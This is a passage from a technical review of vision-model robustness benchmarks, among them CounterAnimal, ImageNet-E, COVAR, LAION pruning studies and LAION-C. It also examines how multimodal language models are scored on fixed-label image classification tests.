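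This method probably underestimates the background effect, because it detects misleading backgrounds but not the absence of helpful ones. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, CLIP recognises a water ouzel, a river bird, from the surrounding water. If the same bird stood on dry ground and CLIP misclassified it based on its feathers, the method would attribute the error to the bird, although the missing water caused it. Grey backgrounds avoid this problem because they remove helpful water as well as misleading grass, which may be one reason Rubinstein and colleagues found a larger share.

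Wang and colleagues don't appear to have replied to either criticism. Their original paper addresses part of the criticism, since the LAION counts suggest that most of the uncommon backgrounds are rare in CLIP's training data. But a rare background may come with a rare pose or coat, and the counts can't separate their effects.

Researchers still use CounterAnimal as a background test. *Birds of a Feather* trains classifiers on pairs such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, each photographed against only one background, and then tests them mainly with the backgrounds swapped. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes success on this test as requiring features of the animal itself. But if the ptarmigans on snow are white, a classifier that has learned to look for a white bird will also fail, even though plumage is a feature of the animal. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026)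 are more cautious in *SWORDBENCH*. They also use CounterAnimal, but point out that natural photographs lack matched pairs with and without a given feature, and they measure whether a method has removed a bias only on synthetic pairs.

### Keeping the object and changing the rest

Moving the same object to a new background measures the background's effect directly. Waterbirds, an older dataset, does this by pasting cut-out birds onto pictures of land or water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. But pasting leaves visible edges, and the bird's lighting may not match the scene.

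Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, used a diffusion model to blend animals and backgrounds more smoothly. They made 11 edited versions of each of 4,352 ImageNet photographs in which the animal had been outlined by hand. To change a background, they added noise to the photograph and let the diffusion model remove it in 50 steps. At each step they restored the original animal and steered the rest towards a simpler or more complex texture. To change the animal's size, position or direction, they erased it, filled the hole, and blended a resized, moved or rotated copy into the scene.

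Editing can itself damage a picture, so as a control, Li and colleagues added and removed the noise without steering the background. The first row below gives accuracy in per cent before editing, and the other rows give the percentage points lost.

| Edit | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-B | CLIP (zero-shot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 92.7 | 95.4 | 96.4 | 80.0 |
| Control | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
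| Simpler background | 7.3 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 11.6 |
| More complex background | 13.4 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 15.3 |
| Random other background | 13.3 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 20.1 |
| Background steered to cause errors | 29.9 | 26.6 | 16.5 | 36.1 |
| Animal shrunk to 5% of the picture | 21.3 | 14.5 | 9.5 | 25.3 |
| Shrunk animal moved at random | 26.5 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| Animal rotated at random | 25.1 | 15.0 | 13.0 | 21.6 |

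Li and colleagues call the damage from editing negligible, which is fair for the ImageNet-trained networks but not for CLIP, since it loses 4.9 points on the control alone. Subtracting the control loss from the loss on complex backgrounds leaves about 10 points for CLIP and 11 for ResNet-50, so the two are closer than they appear in the table. The control also leaves out the steering, so it can't measure any damage the steering does. Even the simpler backgrounds lowered every model's score, although Li and colleagues expected animals to stand out better against them. Either the original surroundings were helping the models, or the steering did some harm.

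Shrinking the animal lowers performance much more than moving it does. Once animals had been shrunk to 5% of the picture, moving them lowered performance by only about 3 to 5 more points. A photographer who steps back to include an unusual landscape also makes the animal smaller, which may matter more than the landscape.

Li and colleagues also tried to repair a ResNet-50 by swapping backgrounds in 8,781 training photographs. Its accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ordinary ImageNet and by 1.3 on ImageNet-E. The drop on edited pictures didn't shrink, so this general improvement isn't good evidence that the network relies less on backgrounds.

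### Edits requested in words

Newer editing models accept instructions in plain language, so researchers can ask for a beach or a kitchen without designing a loss function. LANCE (2023) writes a caption for a photograph, has a language model change one part of the caption, such as the setting, and edits the photograph to match. Dataset Interfaces (also 2023) learns a new "word" for each class from example photographs and has a diffusion model draw that class in a requested setting. LANCE starts from a particular object, though its editor may alter that object. Dataset Interfaces draws a new object each time, so its comparisons mix background effects with differences between objects, much as CounterAnimal's do.

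Agarwal and colleagues built their benchmark, COVAR, with text-guided editing. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used Emu2, an image-editing model, to place each object in 20 settings, which gave 33,000 pictures. CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. Some classes lost almost nothing and others lost more than 50 points, so an average can hide how much classes differ in their dependence on the background.

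Each edited picture also had versions with other changes, such as a smaller object or a new viewpoint. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 52.2% with the new backgrounds alone to 25.0% when the object was also smaller and 26.1% when the viewpoint also changed. The two losses are almost equal, but the region analysis suggests different causes. The share of errors driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9% for smaller objects but only to 16.8% for new viewpoints.

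The 23.8 points are an upper estimate of the background effect, because Emu2 redraws the picture and may change details of the animal. In the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), people rated the edits an average of 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the main object. This rules out severe damage to the animal, but it is weaker evidence that the edits preserved the markings that separate similar species. Confusions between similar classes were still the most common error on COVAR.

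### What each design can prove

Of the designs here, only paired edits can show what caused a single error. If a model recognises an animal in the original photograph and in a control edit but not after the background is changed, and people still recognise the animal in the changed image, then the background change caused the error. ImageNet-E comes closest to meeting these conditions, though its control covers only background edits. COVAR's pairs support the same kind of argument, but it is less certain that the animal stayed the same.

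Masking can estimate how much of a performance gap between two groups of photographs would remain without the background, but it can't establish the cause of a particular error. A map of important regions shows which parts of an image a model used for one answer, but not what it would have answered with a different background. CounterAnimal's raw drops show that CLIP does worse on certain groups of real photographs. Whatever the reason, this is useful to know if a model will be used on such photographs.

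Swapping the animals between CounterAnimal's two groups would separate the effects properly. A researcher would paste animals from the common photographs onto uncommon backgrounds, and animals from the uncommon photographs onto common ones. As a control, the researcher would also cut out each animal and paste it back onto its own background. The swap would provide the accuracy missing from the formula for the background effect, and the control would show how much of any loss in accuracy came from the editing. None of these studies did this.

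## What counts as out-of-distribution for a model trained on the web

Wang and colleagues object that the older hard tests target networks trained on ImageNet. The same objection applies to the term "out-of-distribution", which researchers still use for ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-C. A test is out-of-distribution for a model if its pictures are unlike the model's training data, so the term means little without a named training set. Drawings are out-of-distribution for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's photographs but may be ordinary for a CLIP model trained on the web.

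### Unfamiliar pictures and hard pictures

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) defines a test as out-of-distribution if its pictures X and labels Y come from a distribution P_test(X, Y) that differs from the training distribution P_train(X, Y). Image benchmarks usually change only P(X), the kind of picture, and keep P(Y | X), the right label for a given picture, so a sketch of a dog is still labelled "dog". The survey adds that no model can generalise to a test that has nothing in common with its training data, so a useful test has to differ from that data in some ways and resemble it in others.

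Under this definition, whether a picture is out-of-distribution doesn't depend on the model's score. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) likewise argues that it depends on the task and the training set, not on the network. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) also starts from a reference distribution, and contrasts its definition with a rival one that treats pictures as out-of-distribution if the model cannot generalise to them. Under the rival definition, we couldn't say that a model failed on familiar pictures or succeeded on unfamiliar ones, though both happen. Norwich and Norfolk terriers are hard to tell apart even though ImageNet has hundreds of training photographs of each. A photograph too dark to make out is hard for everyone, although the web is full of dark photographs. Robustness tests look for success on unfamiliar pictures, so a test made of familiar ones can't measure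 robustness, however hard they are.

### What the web already contains

Web collections include the drawings that ImageNet's builders tried to leave out. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates of 1,553 of ImageNet-Sketch's 50,889 drawings in LAION-400M, but of only 18 in ImageNet's training set. Many other LAION images show the same kind of object in the same style without being copies. A sketch of a dog is therefore not out-of-distribution for a model that trained on many similar sketches.

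The corruptions in ImageNet-C are also common on the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and related words, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression damage. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) offers some evidence that training on such pictures helps models handle these corruptions. It compares models trained on real pictures with counterparts trained on generated ones, which mostly lack these flaws. With one kind of noise added to the test images, CLIP's accuracy fell from 68.3% to 44.1%, and its counterpart's fell from 55.1% to 19.9%. Generated pictures differ from photographs in other ways, so training on flawed pictures may not explain the whole difference.

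A test can still be hard for a model that saw similar images in training. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that zero-shot CLIP gets only about 24.5% accuracy on ImageNet-C, probably at the strongest corruption level, which such studies normally use. Heavy noise destroys detail that a model needs, even if the model has seen noisy pictures before.

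### Removing the most similar training images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested the exposure argument by deleting the suspicious images and retraining CLIP. They measured the similarity of two images as the cosine similarity of their vectors in a CLIP image encoder. This similarity predicts accuracy well. A CLIP model trained on LAION got 35% of the ImageNet-Sketch drawings right when the nearest LAION image was not very close (a similarity of 0.38), and up to 69% when LAION contained a near copy. But the drawings with close matches may also be the most typical ones, which would be easier anyway, so the experiment had to change the training data:

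1. Remove duplicates from LAION-400M, which leaves about 200 million images, and add ImageNet's training images with simple captions.
2. For each test picture, find the most similar ImageNet training image and note the similarity.
3. Delete every LAION image that is closer to the test picture than that.
4. Train a new CLIP ViT-B/32 on what remains.

After step 3, the collection is no closer to any test image than ImageNet is. The table shows percent accuracy on each test set before and after pruning for that set.

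| Test set | Images removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.21 | 44.78 |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.90 | 69.48 |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 43.99 | 43.73 |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.33 | 22.99 |

The losses from pruning are small. The trend among ImageNet-trained networks predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch for a model with the pruned CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, but the pruned CLIP got 44.78%, about 31 points higher. Before pruning, CLIP was about 36 points above the trend, so the deleted images account for roughly 15% of its effective robustness there. LAION was hardly closer to ImageNet-A and ObjectNet than ImageNet already was, so there was little to delete for those two sets, and near copies are not a good explanation for CLIP's lead on them.

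Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that high similarity between training and test images cannot explain most of CLIP's performance. For a test sketch of a dog, however, they deleted only very similar sketches of dogs from the training data and left other sketches in place. They also measured similarity with a CLIP encoder and cannot guarantee that it found every similar image. The choice of encoder probably matters less than the remaining sketches, since a larger CLIP model ranked the similarities in much the same way.

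### Separating photographs from renditions

The same group then removed whole styles instead of near neighbours. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), they labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They trained classifiers on these labels and set the thresholds so that 98% of the validation images a classifier accepted were of the right kind. This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions.

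The classifiers also showed that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the earlier experiment's pruned collection, or more than 11 million images. By the same strict count, renditions make up at least 7.9% of the unpruned LAION collection and 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

The next table compares CLIP ViT-B/32 models trained on datasets of equal size. The classifiers had already removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. Accuracy is in percent, averaged over five sets of photographs and seven sets of renditions.

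| Training images (57 million) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 13 million replaced with renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| Random LAION images | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Without renditions in training, CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions but none on photographs. The two experiments are compatible because one removed the training images closest to each test picture, while the other removed the style. CLIP doesn't need to have trained on a sketch much like the one in the test, but it does seem to need many sketches in its training data. ImageNet-R is therefore out-of-distribution relative to LAION-Natural but not relative to LAION, and a web-trained model's high score on ImageNet-R is weak evidence of how it handles an unseen style.

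CLIP's robustness on ordinary photographs most likely comes from the greater variety of web photographs. The model trained only on photographs was as far above the ImageNet trend on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 as models trained on mixed LAION images, and neither near copies nor renditions explain the lead on these sets.

These CLIP models are weak by current standards, and their training sets are about a hundredth the size of PE-Core's 5.4 billion pairs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold at larger scales because the relative loss stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million images. They also found that a model trained on more photographs needed fewer added renditions to reach a given score, so a very large collection may need only a small share of renditions.

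*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model can combine classes and styles it has seen separately, for example by using sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to recognise a sketch of a dog. The researchers trained small CLIP models on captioned ImageNet photographs plus chosen parts of DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes in several styles, and tested every model on sketches of the same group of classes.

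| Training pictures besides photographs | Accuracy on the sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2 |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1 |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes that are not answer options | 36.9 |
| Four other styles, and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

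Training on other styles greatly improved accuracy on sketches, even when the training data contained no sketches. Adding sketches of other classes didn't help at all when those classes were among the answer options, perhaps because the model learned that every sketch belongs to one of them. Adding sketches of classes outside the options did raise accuracy. On Quickdraw, a set of very crude drawings, Kempf and colleagues found that CLIP failed even after training on varied styles. How far an image is out-of-distribution therefore depends on which combinations of class and style the model has seen, as well as on the style itself.

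### Six distortions designed to be new

If the web contains every natural kind of image distortion, a test of unfamiliar distortions has to use artificial ones. On this reasoning, LAION-C applies six artificial distortions, at five strengths each, to 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 labelled images on which researchers usually score models.

| Distortion | Effect on the photograph | Mildest | Strongest |
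|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and displaces the colour channels | 4 regions, by 8% of the width | 20 regions, by 200% |
| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent line segments | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers it with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
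| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the cells of a 14 × 14 grid in a checkerboard pattern | By 50 steps | By 150 to 255 steps |

Geometric Shapes hides 62% of the object at the mildest strength and 93% at the strongest. Stickers hides 66% and 92%.

Li, Klein and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat, chair and tool, so that people could learn the list. They picked 273 photographs per broad class, excluding by hand any that also showed an object from another class, which should keep label errors rare. The set has 16 × 273 × 6 × 5 = 131,040 images. They tested 58 vision models, most of which have 1,000 outputs. For these, they averaged the model's probabilities over the ImageNet classes within each broad class and took the broad class with the highest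 average as its answer.

Nineteen students were also tested in a dark laboratory. Each saw 600 distorted images for 2.5 seconds apiece, then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons, giving 11,400 answers in total. The students practised first on clean images and on distortions that did not appear in the main test, and earned a bonus for every block of 60 images in which they scored above 90%.

### How good the evidence for novelty is

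Li and colleagues argue that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is, based on a search for similar images, the models' scores, and a statistical distance between image collections.

The search showed that ImageNet-C's corruptions occur on the web. Li and colleagues report no similar search for LAION-C's distortions, so they have not shown that those are absent. Photomosaics and glitch art are established genres, and the code for Glitched builds on a public program for making glitch art. LAION probably contains pictures like the mildest versions of those two distortions. It is more plausible that the distortions are rare in LAION than that models have never been trained on them.

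The models' scores are weaker evidence that LAION-C is out-of-distribution. Their scores plateau on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but are lower and more spread out on LAION-C. Li and colleagues reason that if a model nearly solves one test and fails another, the second is likely to be more out-of-distribution. But a test can also be harder because its distortions remove more information. Li and colleagues started from a larger pool of distortions, noticed that models coped well with the simpler ones, and chose ones that were hard enough. They then tuned the strengths so that either people or a ViT-B would fall to chance at the top level. LAION-C would therefore be harder than ImageNet-C even if mosaics were common on the web, so it is circular to use its difficulty as proof of its novelty.

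A ViT-L/14 initialized from OpenAI's CLIP gets 98.6% on Luminance Checkerboard, one of the six distortions. Such checkerboards seem unlikely to be common on the web, so a strong model can probably handle a distortion easily even if it has hardly ever seen it.

The distance is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which summarises each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its images' feature vectors:

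FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With features from a CLIP ViT-B, the FID is about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This is the best of the three kinds of evidence, because it compares both tests directly with the training data and doesn't depend on whether any model gives the right label. But both tests use ImageNet photographs, and Li and colleagues give no FID between LAION and the undistorted versions, so the photographs must account for some of each distance. LAION-C also covers only 16 broad classes, and if the comparison used all of ImageNet-C's 1,000 classes, the narrower content would add to LAION-C's distance. FID also compares whole collections, so a few thousand mosaics among 400 million images would barely affect it.

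The nearest-neighbour measure from the pruning experiment would answer the question better, since it finds the closest training image for each test picture. *OODBench* (2026) comes closer to this for multimodal language models by measuring how much the training corpora of open models overlap in meaning with its own source pictures. It estimates with 95% confidence that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of such models. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can run the same check on GPT-4o or Gemini.

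Distortions can also stop being novel, because distorted pictures that researchers post online can end up in the next web-scale collection. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, but the benchmark's code is public, and *Back to Source* (2026), a study of models that adapt during testing, has already applied the LAION-C distortions to other image sets.

### How much of the difficulty is unfamiliarity

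Fine-tuning can show whether a distorted image still contains enough information to classify it. Li and colleagues took a ViT-H pretrained on two billion LAION image-text pairs and then trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on about 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions applied. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Distortion | Before | After | After, strongest level only |
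|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 47.7 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 90.0 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 93.4 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 92.5 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 73.7 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 14.3 |
| None (ordinary photographs) | 99.8 | 99.2 | – |

The gains from training are better evidence of unfamiliarity than the low scores are. Training on Vertical Lines raised accuracy by 42 points, so most of the model's errors there came from lack of training on the distortion, not from missing information. At the strongest level of Stickers, the model scored only slightly above chance (6.25%) even after training, so those images are hard whatever a model was trained on. The gains don't prove that the distortions are absent from LAION, because training on ImageNet-C's blur and noise would presumably help too, and Li and colleagues did not run that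 comparison.

The table's accuracies before fine-tuning are doubtful for two distortions. It gives 64.4% on Geometric Shapes and 24.6% on Stickers, but the accuracies Li and colleagues report for each distortion strength average about 12% and 45%. The averages for the other four distortions match the table. The gain from fine-tuning could therefore be as small as 16 points on Stickers, and much larger than the table suggests on Geometric Shapes.

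The ViT-L/14 above beats the fine-tuned model on Luminance Checkerboard without any special training. The fine-tuned scores are therefore only a lower bound on what is possible, though Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound that no normal model can be expected to reach.

### Whether LAION-C separates models better

Another argument for a new benchmark is that it can show differences between models. Li and colleagues report that the scores of nine LAION-trained models have a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on other out-of-distribution sets. But the 27-point figure combines scores from all five distortion strengths, so it includes every model's drop from near-perfect to near-chance scores as the distortions get stronger. The published averages of four LAION-trained models (57.3%, 54.8%, 42.3% and 36.4%) have a standard deviation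 of only 9 or 10 points.

LAION-C still separates strong models well, and it ranks them somewhat differently from ImageNet-C. Among 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Kendall's τ between the two rankings is 0.66, so they put about 83% of model pairs in the same order. ImageNet-C still separates strong models better than this comparison suggests, since DINOv3, PE-Core and SigLIP 2 differ widely on it.

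The top model, EVA-G, gets 67.5% on LAION-C, and a smaller related model, EVA02-L, gets 66.8%. Both first learned to fill in hidden parts of about 30 to 38 million images, far fewer than LAION's two billion image-text pairs. The best LAION-trained model in the published table gets 57.3%, and a ResNet-50 gets 19.9%. Having more web data evidently isn't what helps most on LAION-C.

### People and models on the same distortions

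The next table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over the five distortion strengths. The "best" columns show the highest score on each distortion, so the best person or model can differ between rows. The GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scores come from a sample of 48,000 images.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best vision model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
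| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 (EVA-G) | 54.1 | 50.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people. On Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers, the best model is 18 to 41 points ahead of the best person, a gap too large to be due to chance. On the other three distortions, the two are within five points. Each student apparently saw only two of the distortions, so the best person is the best of about six, while the best model is the best of many more. This gives the models a small advantage where the scores are close.

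People also had only 2.5 seconds per picture on LAION-C, which is long enough to see a picture but perhaps not to puzzle out a checkerboard. In the study of unusual poses, people did better without a time limit than after a glimpse. The finding applies to quick recognition, and people who could study each picture might well do better.

GPT-4o and Gemini beat the average person overall but not on Mosaic or Glitched, and Gemini also falls behind on Vertical Lines. Their mistakes suggest that they focus on parts of an image and miss the whole. For example, GPT-4o called a mosaic of a fruit a butterfly because many of the tiles showed butterflies, and its errors on Stickers typically came from naming what the patches showed.

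Li and colleagues also argue that the models succeed by different means than people do. Their evidence is error consistency (κ), which measures how much two observers agree on which images they get wrong. Between people and models, κ ranged from about 0 to 0.45, depending on the model. Those values are well below 1, but EVA-G and the average person differ so much in accuracy that their κ could not exceed about 0.6. No two people saw the same image, so Li and colleagues could not calculate κ between people, and nobody knows whether two people would have agreed much more than a person and a model did. Klein and colleagues found agreement among people on older distorted photographs, which makes Li and colleagues' conclusion plausible for LAION-C but does not prove it.

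So far, Li and colleagues can also only guess at why the models lead. They suspect that on Stickers and Geometric Shapes, models use scraps of background that remain visible around the hidden object, such as water that would help identify a boat or a fish. They could have tested this by repeating the distortions on photographs with the background removed. They also suggest that training to fill in hidden regions helps the EVA models. But BEiT-v2 learned in a similar way, and its large version gets only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, less than a ResNet-50.

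### From artificial distortions to real use

The plain-language summary of *LAION-C* presents the benchmark as a step towards models that are more reliable in the real world. Cameras don't produce photographs covered in 1,200 stickers, so the link between the benchmark and real-world reliability has to be indirect. A model that handles strange distortions may also handle strange conditions that nobody thought to test.

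Some evidence from a related task supports an indirect link of this kind. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on ordinary street photographs. They scored each network on photographs with ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions and on real photographs taken in snow, rain or fog, or at night. The correlation between the two scores across networks was 0.759, so networks that did well on the artificial test usually did well on the real one.

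Individual artificial corruptions predicted real-world performance much less reliably. The correlation between artificial and real conditions was 0.867 for snow but 0.349 for fog, and it was 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. The overall correlation may be high partly because better networks do better on everything. Agnihotri and colleagues could make these comparisons because each artificial corruption had a rough counterpart outdoors. LAION-C's distortions have none, and nobody seems to have checked whether LAION-C scores predict performance on real photographs any better than ImageNet-C scores do. Gains on artificial corruptions don't always carry over to real photographs. In Baek and colleagues' experiment with ImageNet-ES, training that raised a ResNet-50's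 score on ImageNet-C slightly lowered its score on real, badly exposed photographs.

Real pictures can be unlike ordinary web photographs too. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that foundation models did well on controlled datasets but often did worse on real ones, including wildlife-camera photographs, satellite images and slides of human tissue. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues cite zero-shot scores of 7.45% on the wildlife photographs and 12.96% on the satellite images for a CLIP ViT-B/32. These low scores may be partly due to unfamiliar class names rather than unfamiliar pictures. Even so, someone who plans to use a model on satellite images will learn more from testing it on a few hundred labelled satellite images than from its LAION-C score.

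## Putting a fixed-label test to a model that answers in words

A ResNet-50 has one output per class, so its answer is always one of the benchmark's labels. CLIP's answer is too, because it compares the image with every class name and picks the closest match. A multimodal language model writes text, which may not match any label. For a photograph that annotators labelled "suspension bridge", Qwen3-VL answered "Brooklyn bridge". The Brooklyn Bridge is a suspension bridge, but its name isn't an ImageNet class, so the scorer has to decide whether the answer counts. Several of the new hard-image tests publish language models' scores beside CLIP's, and the language models' scores depend heavily on such decisions.

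### From a written answer to a class

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel and colleagues compare the three formats that researchers had been using and add a repaired version of the second:

- In multiple choice, the prompt offers the correct class and a few wrong ones, called distractors. The model returns the letter of its choice. Four options are standard.
- In the closed-world format, the prompt contains all 1,000 class names, and the model must return the one that best describes the main object. The scorer ignores capital letters but otherwise accepts only an exact match.
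- In the open-world format, the prompt contains no list. The model names the main object as specifically as it can, and the scorer finds the class name closest in meaning.
- In the repaired closed-world format (CW+), the model sees the full list, and the scorer moves any off-list answer to the nearest class instead of marking it wrong.

To find the nearest class, a text encoder g turns the answer a and every class name y into vectors. The scorer then picks the class with the highest cosine similarity:

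ŷ = argmax over y of cos(g(a), g(y))

This is zero-shot classification applied to the model's own words instead of the picture, so the score also depends on the encoder. GPT-4o's open-world accuracy on 31,250 ImageNet photographs ranged from 63.9% to 70.9%, depending on the encoder and on whether the class names stood alone or inside short phrases. Qwen3-VL's ranged from 57.7% to 68.7%. Kisel and colleagues report each model with the encoder that gave it the highest accuracy on these photographs, which slightly favours the language models.

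### How the wrong options set the score

Kisel and colleagues compared the formats by running four models on the same 625 photographs, one from each class they had re-annotated. The table gives accuracy against the original labels, in per cent. The first three columns show results for multiple choice with four options.

| Model | Random distractors | Similar class names | Classes that EVA-02 confuses | All 1,000 classes |
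|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.62 | 95.86 | 90.66 | 74.69 |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.34 | 93.13 | 85.80 | 64.16 |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.64 | 92.68 | 83.72 | 63.68 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.28 | 88.59 | 79.93 | 42.56 |

The four models score within 0.4 points of each other with random distractors but are 32 points apart with the full list. The answer format can therefore saturate a test even when the images can still distinguish the models.

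Whether GPT-4o beats the classifiers also depends on the format. On the same photographs, SigLIP 2 g-opt gets 83.8% and EVA-02 gets 90.2%, both choosing among all 1,000 classes. GPT-4o is nine points ahead of EVA-02 with random distractors, level with it when the distractors are classes that EVA-02 confuses with the correct one, and more than 15 points behind it when GPT-4o also chooses from the full list.

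Random distractors are easy because a model's usual wrong answer is seldom among them. Suppose a model ranks the correct class r-th out of 1,000. With the full list, it is right only if r = 1. With three random distractors, it is wrong only if one of the r − 1 classes it prefers happens to be drawn, so its chance of being right is

P(r) = C(1000 − r, 3) / C(999, 3)

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from n. For r = 2, this is 99.7%. A model that takes every Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier would almost never lose a point for it. The chance is still 97% for r = 10 and 73% for r = 100.

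Similar class names make better distractors, but not reliably. Kisel and colleagues found similar names with BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors. For "computer keyboard", this produced "typewriter keyboard" and "laptop computer", which are hard to rule out, but for "lens cap" it produced "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which are easy to rule out. Distractors chosen from EVA-02's confusion matrix, a table of which classes that network mistakes for which, were harder for all four models.

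Random distractors also hide wrong labels. The annotators rejected the original label on 88 of the 625 photographs. GPT-4o disagreed with the original labels on only two or three photographs, so it must have chosen the rejected label on nearly all of those 88. The random options rarely include a better answer. If the options for a suspension bridge were "pier", "teapot", "hamster" and "violin", "pier" would be the best one. For the 36 photographs that have a single corrected label, Kisel and colleagues offered GPT-4o the rejected and corrected labels together, and it chose the corrected one only about half the time.

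### Answers that are not on the list

Kisel and colleagues saw no off-list answers with four options, but such answers were common for some models with 1,000. The next table covers all 31,250 re-annotated photographs and again shows accuracy in per cent, measured against the original labels.

| Model | Off-list answers (%) | Closed world | Closed world, repaired | Open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
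| InternVL3.5 | 0.9 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 62.0 |

LLaVA-OneVision trails Qwen3-VL by 20 points in the closed-world format, which gives the model a list of 1,000 names, but by only 7 points in the open-world format. Much of its trouble evidently comes from handling the list rather than the pictures. GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 do better with the list than without it, so each format favors some models.

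The repair recovers fewer answers than the paper's summary figures suggest. Kisel and colleagues report that it maps between 31% and 44% of off-list answers to a correct class, depending on the model. Those figures include photographs that show no ImageNet class, for which the scoring accepts any answer. Without those photographs, the share is 21% for InternVL3.5, 23% for GPT-4o, 32% for Qwen3-VL and 40% for LLaVA-OneVision.

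Some of the off-list answers that Kisel and colleagues call hallucinations are reasonable. About 35% of GPT-4o's off-list answers were part of a listed class name, 3% were names from another widely used list of ImageNet classes, and 6% were statements that it didn't know. GPT-4o also gave off-list answers more often when the annotators had found no valid class, doing so on 16.4% of those photographs. An ordinary classification test can't reward a model for declining to answer. *MMOOC* (2026), a set of 41,000 question-answer pairs, scores models both on answering correctly despite distracting context and on refusing when they should.

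The answer format and the number of photographs per request also affect accuracy. When LLaVA-OneVision had to return a class's number instead of its name, its accuracy on the 625 photographs fell from 42.6% to 7.7%. Sending it ten photographs at a time instead of one cut its accuracy to 27.2%, while the accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL hardly changed.

Sorting the photographs by class had the opposite effect. When every batch contained only one class, accuracy on a larger sample of 6,250 photographs rose from 75.8% to 86.0% for GPT-4o and from 63.5% to 77.0% for Qwen3-VL, because the models tended to give all the pictures in a batch the same label. A researcher who reads a test set from disk folder by folder could inflate a score this way without noticing.

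### Why earlier papers disagreed

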